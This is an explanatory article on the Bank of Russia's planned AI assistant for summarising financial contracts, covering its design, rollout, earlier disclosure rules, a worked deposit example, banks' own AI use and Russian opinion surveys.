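# The Bank of Russia's planned AI assistant for consumers of financial products

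## What the Bank of Russia announced and how the assistant should work

On 13 November 2026, Mikhail Mamuta, a deputy governor of the Bank of Russia, told journalists that people in Russia who take out a deposit, a mortgage, a credit card or car insurance will soon have an AI assistant to help them with the contract. The assistant should read the contract and give the customer a short notice of the important terms. Mamuta spoke on the sidelines of the "Focus on the Client" conference. *Банк России планирует запустить ИИ-помощника в начале 2027 года* (2026), an article by the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ (Prime), quotes him at length.

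On 27 November, Mamuta told the state news agency RIA Novosti that development had reached its final stage, according to ПРАЙМ's *Банковский ИИ-помощник находится на завершающем этапе, заявил Мамута* (2026). He expected the assistant to be available the following year in every channel through which banks and insurers sell their products, with other kinds of financial firm joining later. He also told TASS, another state agency, that the assistant "should appear in 2027" and will help people understand the main features and risks of common financial products, according to Life.ru's *Мелкий шрифт больше не помеха* (roughly, "Small print is no longer a problem", 2026).

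The Bank of Russia is the country's central bank. It sets interest rates and issues the rouble, and since 2013 it has also regulated the financial market. Its *Russian Financial Market Development Programme for 2026–2028* (2025) calls this double role "megaregulator". The Bank of Russia supervises banks and insurers and also takes complaints from their customers, while some countries leave the protection of financial customers to a separate body, such as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The Bank of Russia (2026) lists protecting citizens' rights in the financial market among its tasks, along with price stability.

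The idea predates the November headlines. The Bank of Russia devoted one sentence of the 2025 programme to an experiment with AI to make financial products more transparent. The FinTech Association, an industry body set up by the Bank of Russia and large financial firms, hosted the experiment. It became the pilot, a trial of AI-written notices that began in 2025 and had ended by October 2026.

### From contract to notice

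The process starts with a customer who is considering one of four products: a deposit, a mortgage, a credit card or comprehensive car insurance. Banks provide the first three and insurers the last. The insurance, known in Russia as casco, covers damage to or theft of the owner's car.

A language model, an AI system that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues, then reads the contract. With further training to follow instructions, such a model can answer questions about a document or summarise it without anyone programming in a list of clauses to look for. Its output depends heavily on the prompt, the written instruction sent with the document. If the prompt is just a request for a summary of a mortgage contract, the model's training largely determines what counts as important. A request for every condition under which the interest rate can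 rise, with clause numbers, produces a narrower answer that a person can check against the contract.

The Bank of Russia wants to control this instruction. The assistant will work from verified prompts, which the regulator has checked and approved. Presumably a bank could not then quietly reword the instruction so that the answer omits an awkward fee.

It is less clear what the regulator will check, because ПРАЙМ describes the assistant once as resting on AI that the regulator has verified and once as following prompts that the regulator has verified. Checking a prompt means reading a text that may be quite short, while checking a model means running it on many contracts and comparing the results with the contracts' actual terms. If the Bank of Russia approves only the prompts, two banks with different models could give customers different notices about the same contract. Mamuta did say that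 no firm would gain the sort of advantage it could get from "its own built-in system", which suggests one common system for everybody, though he did not say so explicitly.

In its *Financial Stability Review*, the Bank of Russia warned that general-purpose AI assistants can give unreliable information and bear no responsibility for the consequences, as ПРАЙМ's *ЦБ назвал риски от использования ИИ для потребителей финуслуг* (2026) reported on 4 December. This concern may help explain why the regulator wants a say in the instructions. The warning is mostly about investment advice, and a customer who pastes a loan contract into a public chatbot is in a somewhat different position, but that customer also gets an answer for which nobody in the financial system has taken responsibility. A verified prompt lets the regulator influence what the chatbot is asked, but showing that the answer is correct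 requires separate evidence.

At the end of the process, the customer receives a summary notice, called a *pamyatka* (a reminder or information sheet) in Russian. In the pilot it was titled "What to pay attention to". Mamuta told RIA Novosti that the notice will point out additional or special terms that affect the final result. The pilot's notices condensed long contracts into the key terms and the points that need attention, according to CNews' *На площадке АФТ успешно завершен пилот по анализу условий финансовых продуктов* (2026), which also mentions exclusions that a person might miss when reading alone.

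A deposit with a changing rate shows what "affecting the final result" can mean. Suppose a bank advertises 16% a year on a six-month deposit, and a customer puts in 100,000 roubles expecting about 8,000 in interest. The contract pays 16% for the first two months and 10% for the remaining four, so the customer will earn about 6,000. Every figure is in the contract and the bank has hidden nothing in a legal sense, but the advertised rate is a poor guide to what the customer will earn. A good notice would state the rate change at the top.

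The notice's effect depends largely on when it arrives, and the public descriptions are imprecise about this. Mamuta said on 27 November that a person will receive it "together with the product itself". CNews writes of a product that the person wants to use, which suggests an earlier moment. A notice shown while customers are still looking around can lead them to choose another bank. One shown beside the signature button is probably less likely to do so, and one that arrives with the signed contract mainly helps them avoid later mistakes.

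Firms are to build the assistant into their own apps, websites and offline channels, and there will be no separate app. The offline channels are presumably branches, though Mamuta did not describe how the assistant would work at a counter. Customers will have nothing to find or install, and people who would never think of asking an AI about a contract will see the notice anyway. But they will encounter the assistant in channels run by the seller. Someone who wants help with a contract signed three years ago may be unable to get it, since the announced design includes no way for people to submit their own documents.

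The assistant Mamuta described would take a contract and produce a notice. He did not mention follow-up questions from the customer or suggest that the assistant would sign, pay for or cancel anything. The word "assistant" may therefore suggest more than the Bank of Russia has described. Mamuta also spoke of an "AI agent", but that term usually means a system that can carry out tasks for its user, which is a much broader function than the one he described.

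### The rollout

On 13 November Mamuta said that the Bank of Russia was preparing a letter to banks and insurers as a first step, and that everything should be technically ready for deployment by the new year. About six months of voluntary use would follow. The regulator would then review the results across a broad customer base and decide how to establish the assistant's use permanently, which could mean compulsory rules.

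As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that the Bank of Russia has sent or published the letter. The bank could have sent it to the firms it supervises without announcing it. Until the text is public, the only public information about the plan is what one official has told journalists and a sentence or two in planning documents.

One of those documents is the draft of the next market programme (2027 to 2029). In September ПРАЙМ's *ЦБ продолжит содействовать внедрению ИИ для повышения качества финуслуг* (2026) quoted the Bank of Russia's promise in the draft to extend the pilot to credit institutions "on an advisory basis". That sentence mentions only credit institutions, but by November Mamuta was including insurers in the first wave, as he had to if car insurance was to be one of the four products. The draft also presents AI as an addition to the key information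 document, a standard sheet with a product's main terms, so the Bank of Russia does not seem to want the new notice to replace the old one.

"Voluntary" here means that firms can choose whether to take part. If a bank declines to offer the assistant, its customers will not see a notice, even if they would have wanted one. The Bank of Russia has relied on voluntary adoption before. In April 2023 it sent an information letter recommending a standard procedure for borrowers who have fallen behind on loans from several lenders. By the time of the 2025 programme, 22 institutions were following it, including banks, microlenders and debt collectors. The Bank of Russia took this as a sign of strong demand, and it also helped prepare amendments to make the procedure binding, since only then would it reach every creditor. Russia has roughly three hundred banks, so 22 is a small number. The assistant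 may well be adopted more widely, since the largest firms are already involved in the pilot, but the precedent suggests that "in all channels" may not mean "at every bank".

Mamuta did not say which results would count as a success. The regulator could count complaints, people who open the notice, or people who drop a product after reading it, and these measures could easily give conflicting results. Six months is also rather short for a mortgage or an insurance policy, where a misunderstood term may not cost the customer anything until a claim or a missed payment.

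If the voluntary period starts in January, it will end around July 2027. From 1 September 2027, a new law will require banks to give customers full information about their products in offices, on websites and in mobile apps, under a common Banking Standard. The Bank of Russia's *Banks to disclose full information on products and services* (2026) does not mention the assistant, and there is no sign yet that the regulator plans to link the two. Still, it would be deciding what to do with the assistant at about the time banks are rebuilding the same website and app screens for the new law.

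### Where the reports differ

The reports do not agree on the date. Some say "early 2027", while the headline of *ЦБ ждет появления ИИ-помощника для потребителей в 2027 году* (2026), from the business daily Vedomosti (Ведомости), gives only the year. Mamuta announced no postponement. He said "from the new year" on 13 November and just "next year" or "2027" two weeks later, but the Vedomosti headline also dates from 13 November, so the vaguer wording was in use from the first day. The Bank of Russia probably hopes to start in January but has not committed itself to a day. Technical readiness by the new year is in any case a weaker promise than a launch at the new year.

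A more important disagreement is about what the assistant is for. *ЦБ* (2026), a report in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета, says it will simplify the *choice* of banking products without promoting any particular firm. CNews also says it will help citizens when they choose. But Mamuta described an assistant that explains one contract. To go further and help someone choose among products, it would need to know the offers of many banks and something about the customer, such as how soon they will need the money back, and then rank the offers. Nothing in the November statements describes this.

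Part of the confusion probably comes from the Bank of Russia's other plans. The September draft, as ПРАЙМ reported it, lists AI that selects products to suit a person's needs separately from AI that summarizes a product's terms. ПРАЙМ's *ИИ в будущем будет помогать людям с выбором банка, заявили в ЦБ* (2026) reported that in July Mamuta described a future in which people let their own AI helpers choose a bank, while the central bank watches for manipulation. That was a forecast about customers' own tools, whereas the contract-reading assistant is planned for sooner and would do less.

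Both descriptions hold in a weaker sense. If every bank's notice follows the same prompts and has the same form, a customer can compare two of them, but still has to collect each one from that bank's app.

### What remains undisclosed

The Bank of Russia has not publicly named the language model or its developer, or said whether all firms will use the same model. It has also not said how much the assistant will cost or who will pay for it. The text of the verified prompts is not public, so outsiders cannot yet know what the model will have to look for.

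There is no list of the firms that will offer the assistant at launch. Mamuta spoke of ten participants in the pilot, but CNews reported eleven companies. The account of the banks' views comes from the regulator. Mamuta said that it has a "good dialogue" with all the banks, and he told journalists that the heads of the largest ones support the plan.

Mamuta's published remarks do not make clear whether "the contract" means the standard form that a bank uses for everyone who opens a certain deposit or the individual document with the customer's name, rate and sum. The difference affects the whole design. If the assistant reads standard forms, a bank needs only one notice per product, and a person could check each notice before any customer saw it. If it reads individual contracts, the notice can be much more precise, but the model has to write a new one every time, a person is unlikely to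 check it first, and personal financial data has to pass through the model.

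## Why the central bank wants it: terms that customers miss

The Bank of Russia wants the assistant partly because financial products develop so quickly that people can't always understand the new ones. Mamuta told TASS on 27 November that this makes them more likely to choose badly, Life.ru reported. A family may take out one or two mortgages in a lifetime, while a large bank signs them every day and can change its terms from month to month.

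The contracts are also long and often consist of several documents. In its December 2024 recommendations on selling through websites and apps, the Bank of Russia describes a "package" that can contain several contracts, applications and consents, all signed with one electronic signature. Someone borrowing through an app may be given the lender's general terms, the individual terms of the loan, an application for add-on services and an insurance policy with its own rules. Presumably few people read all of this on a phone before they sign.

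The bank wrote the documents. It can also see from past customers how many people close a deposit early or miss a card payment, and it can price the product accordingly. Economists call it information asymmetry when a seller knows much more about a product than the buyer. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how this can damage a whole market. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling.

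Something similar can happen with deposits. If savers compare only the highest rate each bank advertises on its website, a bank that plainly states what they will earn loses customers to one that advertises a rate few people will get. In a 2025 letter to banks, the Bank of Russia and Russia's Federal Antimonopoly Service warned that misleading deposit information can give a bank an unjustified advantage over competitors and may break competition law.

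Information asymmetry can exist without anyone behaving badly, whereas misselling means selling a financial product by misleading the customer about what it is or what it costs. Meri Valishvili, an economist at Plekhanov University in Moscow, describes a typical case in Kirill Kashtanov's *Банки перестанут скрывать полную информацию о продуктах и услугах* (2026), an article in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. A customer wants an ordinary deposit, but the bank offers an investment product with a higher possible return and several risks. The customer cannot always get out of the contract afterwards.

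The Bank of Russia has found that some banks list the services of brokers and asset managers in the savings section of their apps or websites. It says the law on advertising does not cover this, because such a listing is not an advertisement. The assistant may not help much either, at least at first. The first four products it covers do not include investments, so a customer whose bank steered them from a deposit into an investment would get no notice about the product they bought.

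### What the complaints show

The Bank of Russia received 391,700 complaints in 2025, about 16% more than the year before, according to the Bank of Russia's *Итоги работы Банка России за 2025 год* (2026), a short version of its annual report. It gives separate figures for a few subjects:

| Subject of complaint | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 338,100 | 391,700 |
| Banks' anti-fraud measures, such as blocked transfers | 18,000 | 40,500 |
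| Consumer lending by banks | 35,400 | 33,500 |
| Telephone fraud | 9,500 | 6,800 |
| Errors in the accident-history coefficient used to price compulsory car insurance | 17,900 | 2,400 |
| Add-on services pushed on people taking car loans | 1,100 | 400 |

These figures only modestly support the case for the assistant. Complaints about anti-fraud measures account for around two fifths of the overall increase, and they have little to do with small print. Complaints about consumer lending fell slightly. More than three quarters of the complaints in 2025 were about subjects outside the table, and the short report has no separate line for any of the assistant's first four products.

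Complaint counts are a poor measure of misunderstanding. A saver who expected 90,000 roubles in interest and received 70,000 may never check the amount, or may blame themselves for not reading the contract.

In the same report, the Bank of Russia says that most of the violations it confirmed involved misleading customers or advising them incorrectly. This finding appears in a description of a new online form for reporting possible violations, so it may cover only cases submitted through that form. Still, it suggests that valid complaints often result from what the firm told the customer.

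### What the supervisors found

In October 2025 the Bank of Russia sent financial firms an information letter listing bad practices its supervisors had found in how firms inform customers. Some information was incomplete or out of date, and some had such complicated grammar that it could be read in two ways. Firms also described the income from a product in one section of a website and the risks or costs in another, or printed important terms in small, hard-to-read type.

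Other entries on the list concern what firms tell customers, or fail to tell them. Some firms promised returns that they could not guarantee. Some compared a product with a bank deposit and mentioned only the product's advantages. Staff sometimes contradicted the written information. Firms also failed to tell customers, in good time before they signed, about the risks or about any right to cancel during a cooling-off period.

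A language model can simplify a tangled sentence, bring together terms that are pages apart and read small type as easily as large. But the supervisors were mostly describing the websites, comparisons and conversations around a contract. An assistant that reads only the contract will not notice that a clerk promised something else. It could still help indirectly, because a customer who hears "18% for six months" and then sees a different figure in the notice has a reason to ask about it.

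The letter also objects to firms telling customers that the Bank of Russia or a state body has approved a product. The assistant's notices may give many people the same impression, since they would be written from the regulator's prompts and shown inside a bank's app.

A summary can also misstate the original. *Market participants should adopt common approach to informing clients* (2025), the Bank of Russia's English summary of the letter, lists among firms' faults that they "do not guarantee investment returns". The Russian letter objects to firms that *do* guarantee them. This is probably a translation error, but someone who read only the summary could not tell that the meaning had been reversed.

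### Earlier remedies

Russia already has several rules meant to make financial terms easier to see, and the strongest apply to loans. Since 2014, lenders have had to set out the individual terms of a consumer loan in a standard table and print its full cost in a box on the first page. The full cost is a yearly percentage that includes interest and certain fees and insurance payments, so a borrower can compare a loan with a low rate and high fees against one with a higher rate and no fees.

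However, the full cost assumes that the borrower pays on schedule. If the rate is low only while the borrower keeps an insurance policy, the figure in the box does not show what the loan will cost after the policy is cancelled. The table can mention such a condition, but the lender's general terms are in a separate document.

Since October 2022, banks have had to print a deposit's minimum guaranteed rate in a frame on the first page of the contract, in type that is easy to read, and show it before a customer opens a deposit online, according to the Bank of Russia's *Banks to disclose minimum guaranteed deposit rate from 1 October 2022* (2022). This is the rate a saver gets without meeting any extra conditions. However, the guarantee holds only if the money stays until the end of the term, as CMR Bank, a Russian bank, states in its table of rates for March 2026. A saver who needs the money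 sooner has to look in another clause for the terms that apply.

The Bank of Russia has also tried short standard documents. In September 2020 it sent banks forms for "product passports", which it had drawn up with the banking associations. According to its letter on the passports, they are meant to present the main facts about a product briefly and accessibly. The summary notice has much the same purpose, but a passport has fixed headings, so somebody has to decide in advance what every customer needs to know.

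In its 2024 recommendations for websites and apps, the Bank of Russia addressed "dark patterns", designs that push customers towards a decision that usually suits the firm and not them. It advised firms not to tick boxes on a customer's behalf or collect consent to a whole list of terms with a single tick. It also advised them to show the price of an add-on service on the screen where the customer accepts or refuses it, in type at least as noticeable as the words of consent. These measures are sensible, but firms have to follow them only where another rule already makes them compulsory. Ten months later, the October 2025 letter still described important terms appearing in small print.

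In an August 2025 letter, the Bank of Russia told banks that its 2017 recommendations on informing people about financial instruments and services do not apply to deposit contracts or to cases covered by newer requirements from 2024. The letter has limited relevance here because it only clarifies which rules apply and gives depositors no new information.

### Letters and promises about deposits

Misleading deposit offers have been a particularly persistent problem. In December 2018, February 2023 and 2025, the Bank of Russia and the antimonopoly service wrote to banks about unfair competition for deposits.

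In the 2025 letter, the two regulators said that banks advertised their highest rates online without showing the conditions for getting them, including when the contract paid different rates in different periods. Some banks gave prominence to a "yield" or "effective rate" that looked better than the contract rate, without properly explaining how they had calculated it. Online calculators had boxes such as "salary client" or "new money" (usually money the saver does not already keep at that bank) ticked by default, so everyone saw the best possible result. The regulators asked banks to stop ticking these boxes in advance and to show the conditions and the minimum guaranteed rate in the same view as the advertised return.

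Kashtanov's *Банки договорились не вводить вкладчиков в заблуждение* (2026) reports that one bank emphasised a 24% rate on a 12-month deposit but paid it for only the first three months. Another offer was for 29%, but only for one month and only for people who also joined a long-term savings programme. The antimonopoly service compared such advertising to the inaccurate pavement signs of currency exchange booths in the 1990s.

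In July 2026 the banks responded with a voluntary memorandum that they had drafted with both regulators. Signatories promise not to stress a maximum rate unless the real conditions appear beside it, and not to use colour or type to hide less attractive terms. All conditions and returns must be visible on one page, with at most one click to a further page. If the rate changes during the term, the bank must describe each stage.

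Sber, VTB, Alfa-Bank, T-Bank and Sovcombank signed an agreement to inform customers honestly about deposit terms. Sofya Sarycheva's *Банки договорились честно информировать клиентов об условиях вкладов* (2026), on the business site RB.RU, reports seven signatories. They have six months, until about January 2027, to bring their websites into line. Voluntary use of the assistant may also begin then.

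It is too early to say whether the memorandum has worked. In late October ПРАЙМ was still warning readers about deposits advertised at up to 22% a year, often with strict conditions. Those offers may have come from banks that had not signed, and the signatories still had time to comply.

An earlier agreement of this kind seems to have worked, which gives some reason for optimism. Seventeen banks, which together issue more than 95% of car loans, joined a memorandum on fair car lending. Complaints about add-on services in car loans then fell by nearly two thirds in 2025, and the Bank of Russia credits the memorandum. But those banks also share a list of dishonest dealers and service providers and stop working with any firm on it. About 280 firms ended up on the list within a year. The deposit memorandum concerns the banks' own websites, so there is no outside dealer to cut off, and Kashtanov's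 account mentions no comparable penalty.

The Bank of Russia has other ways to pressure banks. At the end of 2025, higher fines took effect for banks that violate customers' rights, including by giving incorrect information about deposits. The central bank now also publishes violations and names the banks responsible, and twice a year it ranks banks by the number of justified complaints from their borrowers.

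The Bank of Russia also hopes that the disclosure law due in September 2027 will end dark patterns, according to the Moscow city news agency's *Банки обяжут раскрывать полную информацию о продуктах и услугах* (2026). But Artyom Zhuravlev, a product director at the payments company Paygine, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that an overly formal standard could produce long documents that nobody reads. He thinks the main problem is that the basic rate is easy to see, while fees, limits and the conditions for changing them are in different documents.

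### A deposit worked through

The following deposit is invented. A bank advertises 18% a year on a six-month deposit, and a customer puts in 1,000,000 roubles. The contract pays 18% for the first two months and 12% for the other four. With simple interest, where interest does not itself earn interest, the calculation is:

- First two months: 1,000,000 × 18% × 2/12 = 30,000 roubles.
- Last four months: 1,000,000 × 12% × 4/12 = 40,000 roubles.

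The customer earns 70,000 roubles in total, which is 7% of the deposit over half a year, or a yearly rate of 14%. At the advertised 18% for the whole term, they would have earned 90,000. A competitor offering a flat 15% would have paid 75,000, so a customer who picked the higher advertised rate would have chosen the worse deposit.

Early withdrawal matters even more. Under Russia's Civil Code, a bank that returns a term deposit early pays the rate for demand deposits (money that can be withdrawn at any time), unless the contract sets a different one. If that rate is 0.01% a year and applies to the whole period, a customer who closes the deposit after five months receives about 42 roubles in interest, instead of the 60,000 roubles accrued at the contract rates.

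Some deposits are kinder. People on low incomes who receive certain kinds of state support have been able to open "social deposits" since July 2025, and they keep all the interest they have earned if they close one early. A notice therefore has to state the rule in the contract at hand, since customers cannot safely assume it. For the invented deposit, it would need at least these lines:

| Line | What the notice should state |
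|---|---|
| Rate | 18% a year for months 1 and 2, then 12% for months 3 to 6 |
| Total interest | 70,000 roubles if the money stays for six months, equal to 14% a year |
| Early withdrawal | Interest falls to 0.01% a year for the whole period; after five months you would get about 42 roubles |
| Conditions for the 18% | None, or the exact condition, such as "new money" |
| End of the term | Whether the bank renews the deposit automatically, and at what rate |

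Each line should also give the number of the clause behind it, so that the customer can check.

The existing rules would help this customer a little. If the two rates come with no extra conditions, the minimum guaranteed rate in the frame on page one should be close to 14%. But the frame would not include a reason for the difference from the advertised rate or a warning about the 42 roubles.

Now suppose the 18% rate applies only to new money and this customer's savings were already at the bank. They would get 12% throughout and earn 60,000 roubles. A standard sheet could mention the condition, but the customer would have to work out that they don't meet it.

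### Why AI, and not another form

The argument for AI is strongest here. Whoever designs a form has to guess which terms will matter, and a bank can then put the unwelcome part of a new product in terms the form does not cover. A language model can read the customer's own contract, including clauses that nobody anticipated when writing the prompt. A human adviser could do the same, but paying one to read every credit card agreement would cost far more.

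The invented deposit hardly needs a language model, though. The bank's computers already hold the sum, the dates and both rates, so an ordinary program could fill in most of the table without any risk of misreading a clause. The case for AI is stronger for comprehensive car insurance, where the important terms may be exclusions written in ordinary sentences, and what counts as theft or who may drive the car can differ between insurers.

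The argument also assumes that the model will receive all the terms that bind the customer. A model given only the main contract will miss a fee listed in a separate price list, or an exclusion in insurance rules that the policy only refers to. It will also lack facts about the customer that the documents leave out, such as where their savings were last month. The Bank of Russia has left open whether the assistant will analyse the individual contract or each bank's standard form. If it uses the standard form, it will lose much of its advantage over a product passport.

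Even if the model has the right documents, it has to interpret them correctly, and customers have to notice its output while they can still choose another product.

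## What banks and cautious commentators say

Mamuta has said that the heads of the largest banks support the assistant, but this is a second-hand account, and supporting a voluntary scheme commits a bank to very little. The large banks already use a good deal of their own AI, and what they use it for gives some idea of how they might treat a notice written by someone else.

### The AI that banks already use

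In November 2025 the Bank of Russia published a consultation paper, *Применение искусственного интеллекта на финансовом рынке* (2025), and asked for comments by 30 December. Interfax's *Artificial intelligence becoming widespread at biggest Russian banks* (2025) summarises its findings. Eleven of Russia's 12 "systemically important" banks, whose failure could damage the whole financial system, use AI to judge credit risk, and nine use it to profile customers and tailor offers to them. Chatbots that advise customers are among the tools that run with the least human involvement.

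These banks estimate that AI scores individual borrowers with close to 100% autonomy. Staff build and check the models and decide when to launch them, but a person has to take part only in decisions on complex products and large requests. So one AI system may choose the loan that a customer sees in the app, and another may approve it, before the Bank of Russia's assistant explains the contract.

Of the banks that answered the survey, 24% were actively using AI and 19% were running trials. The rest, more than half, were doing neither and would probably need someone else to supply the assistant. Insurers were further along, with 60% using AI regularly.

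Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, has an assistant in the search bar of its mobile app. Customers write to it in their own words, and the bank's examples include "Pick a deposit for me" and "What loan could I be approved for?" CNews reported, citing the bank's own count, that more than 6.4 million people used it between January and July 2026. The Nizhny Novgorod site В городе N published a fuller version of the bank's press release, labelled as advertising, as *Сбер: 6,4 млн клиентов уже воспользовались персональным ИИ-помощником* (2026).

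Those users sent 15.8 million requests over seven months, or about two and a half each. Monthly requests rose from 1.17 million in January to 2.6 million in July. The release also gives an average of 2.4 million a month, but 15.8 million over seven months is about 2.26 million a month. People asked most often about loans they already had, how much they could borrow and how to get a new loan. They also often asked how to choose a deposit and work out the tax on it.

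The assistant takes into account the products a customer holds at Sberbank, and the deposits it suggests are presumably Sberbank's too. Unlike the assistant Mamuta described, it answers questions and can recommend a product.

These figures measure use, not accuracy. The same is true of a Sberbank vice-president's statement, reported by ПРАЙМ in November 2026, that AI resolves seven in ten customer questions. A customer who gets the wrong date for a loan payment will soon find out, but one who asks the assistant to pick a deposit may be satisfied with the answer and never learn that another bank would have paid more.

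According to ПРАЙМ, Sberbank's first deputy chairman said in October that 1.5 million clients use AI for investment decisions. In December CNews reported that the bank was testing an assistant to forecast customers' large expenses and help reduce them.

At VTB, another of the 12, deputy chairman Vadim Kulik has been more cautious. He says people now start using a new service before they understand it and look into how it works later, according to www1.ru's *A Quarter of Russians Fear Losing Their Jobs Due to AI* (2026). He thinks this makes them less conscious users of technology. Kulik was talking about AI in general, but many people sign financial contracts the same way.

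### What a bank gains and risks

Banks expect to make a lot of money from their own AI. In November 2025 Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, said the bank would spend 350 billion roubles on developing AI in 2026 and earn 1.4 trillion from it over 2024–2026, Interfax reported. VTB had saved 15 billion roubles with AI. A notice about awkward contract terms won't bring in anything comparable and may reduce sales.

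Even so, a bank has reasons to want such a notice. A borrower who knew from the start that cancelling the insurance would raise the interest rate is less likely to complain when it happens, and the Bank of Russia ranks banks by justified complaints from borrowers. A notice also helps banks whose terms are already simple. In the earlier invented example, a competitor offering a flat 15% lost a customer to a deposit that was advertised at 18% but paid 14%. If both banks showed the notice, the competitor would probably keep some of these customers without spending anything on advertising.

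The notice is a nuisance for the bank with the 18% deposit, which would advertise one rate and then show a lower one a few screens later. This bank has the least reason to join a voluntary scheme, although its customers need the notice most. Its absence could also hurt the banks that do join, since people may think a list of warnings means worse terms if a competing bank shows none. A bank that likes the notice might therefore prefer a rule requiring all banks to show it.

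That fits poorly with what banks generally want from AI regulation. At the May 2026 congress of the Association of Banks of Russia, they spoke in favour of flexible rules. Such rules make sense for a bank that is building its own chatbot and wants to change it every month, but a notice that lets customers compare banks needs fixed rules.

A bank's customers would also receive information from two AI systems. Suppose the bank's own assistant recommends the 18% deposit, and the customer then reads in the summary notice that only new money earns that rate. The customer may call the bank, distrust both texts or believe the more favorable one. If the notice is wrong, bank staff will have to explain a mistake in a text generated from someone else's instructions, and they may not be able to correct it.

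A summary notice also creates a design conflict. It works only if the customer stops to read it, and app designers usually try to remove such interruptions. Participants in a September 2026 conference on financial technology described a move towards "invisible finance", in which banks build complicated services so smoothly into everyday life that customers hardly notice them, according to CNews.

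### What Russians tell pollsters

Surveys give very different impressions of how many Russians ask AI about money. The most cautious evidence comes from VCIOM, a state-owned polling organisation. Dmitry Matyushenkov's *ИИ в личных финансах* (2026), a commentary on the site Актуальные комментарии, cites VCIOM data showing that almost a third of Russians had asked AI about money at least once in the past year. The commentary describes this both as asking "financial questions" and as seeking "financial advice". Asking a chatbot what a savings account is fits the first description but not really the second, so the exact survey question matters.

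VCIOM also asked what people would be willing to use AI for. It surveyed 1,301 adults on 25 and 26 August 2026, according to Vitalia Kashevarova's *Опрос: меньше 10% россиян готовы доверять важные финансовые решения ИИ* (2026), on the news site Vesti.ru. This survey is probably also the source of the "almost a third" figure.

| Task | Willing to use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Explaining financial terms and documents | 44% |
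| Getting a further assessment of a financial decision | 36% |
| Explaining economic events | 31% |
| Choosing bank products | 23% |
| Planning savings | 19% |
| Keeping track of income and spending | 16% |
| Regular operations, such as paying bills | 15% |
| Repaying debts and planning pension savings | 11% |
| Important decisions, such as buying a home or investing | 9% |

The survey is fairly encouraging for the Bank of Russia, since respondents most often chose the job it plans for the assistant. But more than half did not choose it, and 67% thought they managed their money better than AI would. Many of these people will be shown the notice anyway, and they may ignore it.

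In the same poll, about 54% said they would give AI extra personal information in return for more accurate recommendations, but only 15% would disclose their account transactions. Their bank already has that data, but customers might still object if a model run by another company needed it, for instance to check whether their savings count as new money.

VCIOM's report on AI in personal finance also sorts people into groups. The largest group, 45%, is not ready to hand AI any financial function, according to ПРАЙМ's *Более 40% россиян не готовы передавать ИИ финансовые функции, показал опрос* (2026). Another 22% see AI mainly as a source of explanations and a "second opinion", and 4% would give it some powers outright. The 22% is lower than the 44% in the table presumably because each person belongs to one group but could choose several tasks.

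VTB's own poll, from November 2026, makes Russians look much keener. It found that 65% of respondents had asked AI about money: 30% regularly and another 35% at least once in the past year. The poll covered 1,500 people aged 18 to 65 in cities of more than a million inhabitants, according to Татар-информ's *65% россиян советуются с нейросетями по деньгам* (2026), but newspapers reported the result as 65% of Russians, including Vedomosti in its headline.

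The two results don't have to conflict. About a quarter of Russia's population lives in cities that large. If 65% of those residents and a little over a fifth of everyone else had asked AI about money, the national figure would be almost a third.

VTB's respondents mostly used AI to compare bank products, understand financial terms and news, or choose a deposit or savings account. More than 60% said they rechecked the answers. More than half of the users had followed AI's advice at least once, according to the Pskov news site ПЛН's *Россияне все чаще обращаются за инвестиционными советами к ИИ* (2026). Of those who made a financial decision on its advice, half said they had saved money, about a third said they had earned some, and only 1% said they had lost any.

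That 1% is a poor measure of how often the advice was bad, because people were judging their own decisions and most could not see what would have happened otherwise. The customer who earned 70,000 roubles on the invented deposit, when a competitor would have paid 75,000, would truthfully tell a pollster that they had made money.

*Невыгодная инвестиция?* (2026), a July article by the broadcaster Moscow 24, gives a much gloomier figure in its summary: 46% of Russians were disappointed with AI's financial recommendations. The summary doesn't name the pollster, describe the sample or give the question. The figure more likely refers to people who had tried AI for this purpose than to all Russians, since only about a third of the population has asked for such recommendations, according to VCIOM. "Disappointed" could also mean that the answer was wrong, too general or merely unwelcome.

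Another bank, Russian Standard, found that the share of people who trust AI to plan their budget had risen from 19% to 60%, Kommersant reported in November. VCIOM's most comparable figures are between 15% and 19%. Banks may be polling people who use digital services more than average, and they have an interest in showing that customers are ready for AI. VCIOM's results look safer as estimates for the whole population.

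### The arguments for caution

The commentators on these surveys discuss AI financial advice in general, not the Bank of Russia's assistant. Some of their arguments also apply to the assistant, but others mostly do not.

Matyushenkov, a political scientist with a law degree, sees benefits in AI. He writes that many people don't understand loans or tax rules well and may not be able to afford a financial consultant, while AI lets them ask a question in ordinary language for little or nothing. He thinks AI is most useful for working with information, such as going through the terms of a loan contract or calculating how much interest a borrower will pay.

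He mainly distinguishes between explaining a product and recommending it. To recommend a loan, an adviser needs to know the borrower's income, other debts, goals and tolerance for risk, which a chatbot often doesn't know. By this standard, the Bank of Russia has chosen the safer task of explaining products.

However, he also warns that AI can use out-of-date information, misread the terms of a particular product or state a wrong conclusion confidently. Misreading the terms would be the worst failure for this assistant, since its only task is to read them. An error does more harm if people treat the answer as a finished professional opinion. They are more likely to do that with a summary notice than with most chatbot answers, because the regulator is involved.

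Maxim Temchenko, a personal finance coach, advises people to recheck what AI tells them and to have a person confirm every operation (*Эксперт Темченко призвал перепроверять финансовые советы нейросетей*, in the weekly Аргументы и факты, 2026). The advice about operations hardly applies to an assistant that cannot move money. Rechecking does apply, but to check the notice fully, a customer would have to read the whole contract, which the notice is meant to spare them. Clause numbers would let customers check the terms the notice mentions, but would not reveal any it left out.

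Temchenko's view that a person should keep the final say seems widely shared. About 80% of Russians think AI should advise people rather than decide for them, according to a poll ПРАЙМ reported in November.

In September 2026 the British broadcaster Sky News reported that AI gave wrong financial recommendations in 57% of cases, according to RT на русском's *Sky News* (2026). One mistake could have cost the owner of a pension account £17,500. But an error rate like this depends heavily on which questions the testers choose, and recommending what to do with a pension is harder than finding the early withdrawal clause in a deposit contract, so the 57% figure shouldn't be applied to the summary notices.

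VCIOM's analysts describe four ways AI in personal finance could develop over the next two or three years, possibly side by side. In one, the "publicly available minimum", banks and state services have a built-in helper that can explain the terms of a loan but does not give a full picture of the market, ПРАЙМ reported. The Bank of Russia's assistant fits this description closely, although the report describes a type of service rather than this assistant in particular. Even if every notice were correct, a borrower could understand every clause of an expensive loan and still not know that a cheaper one existed.

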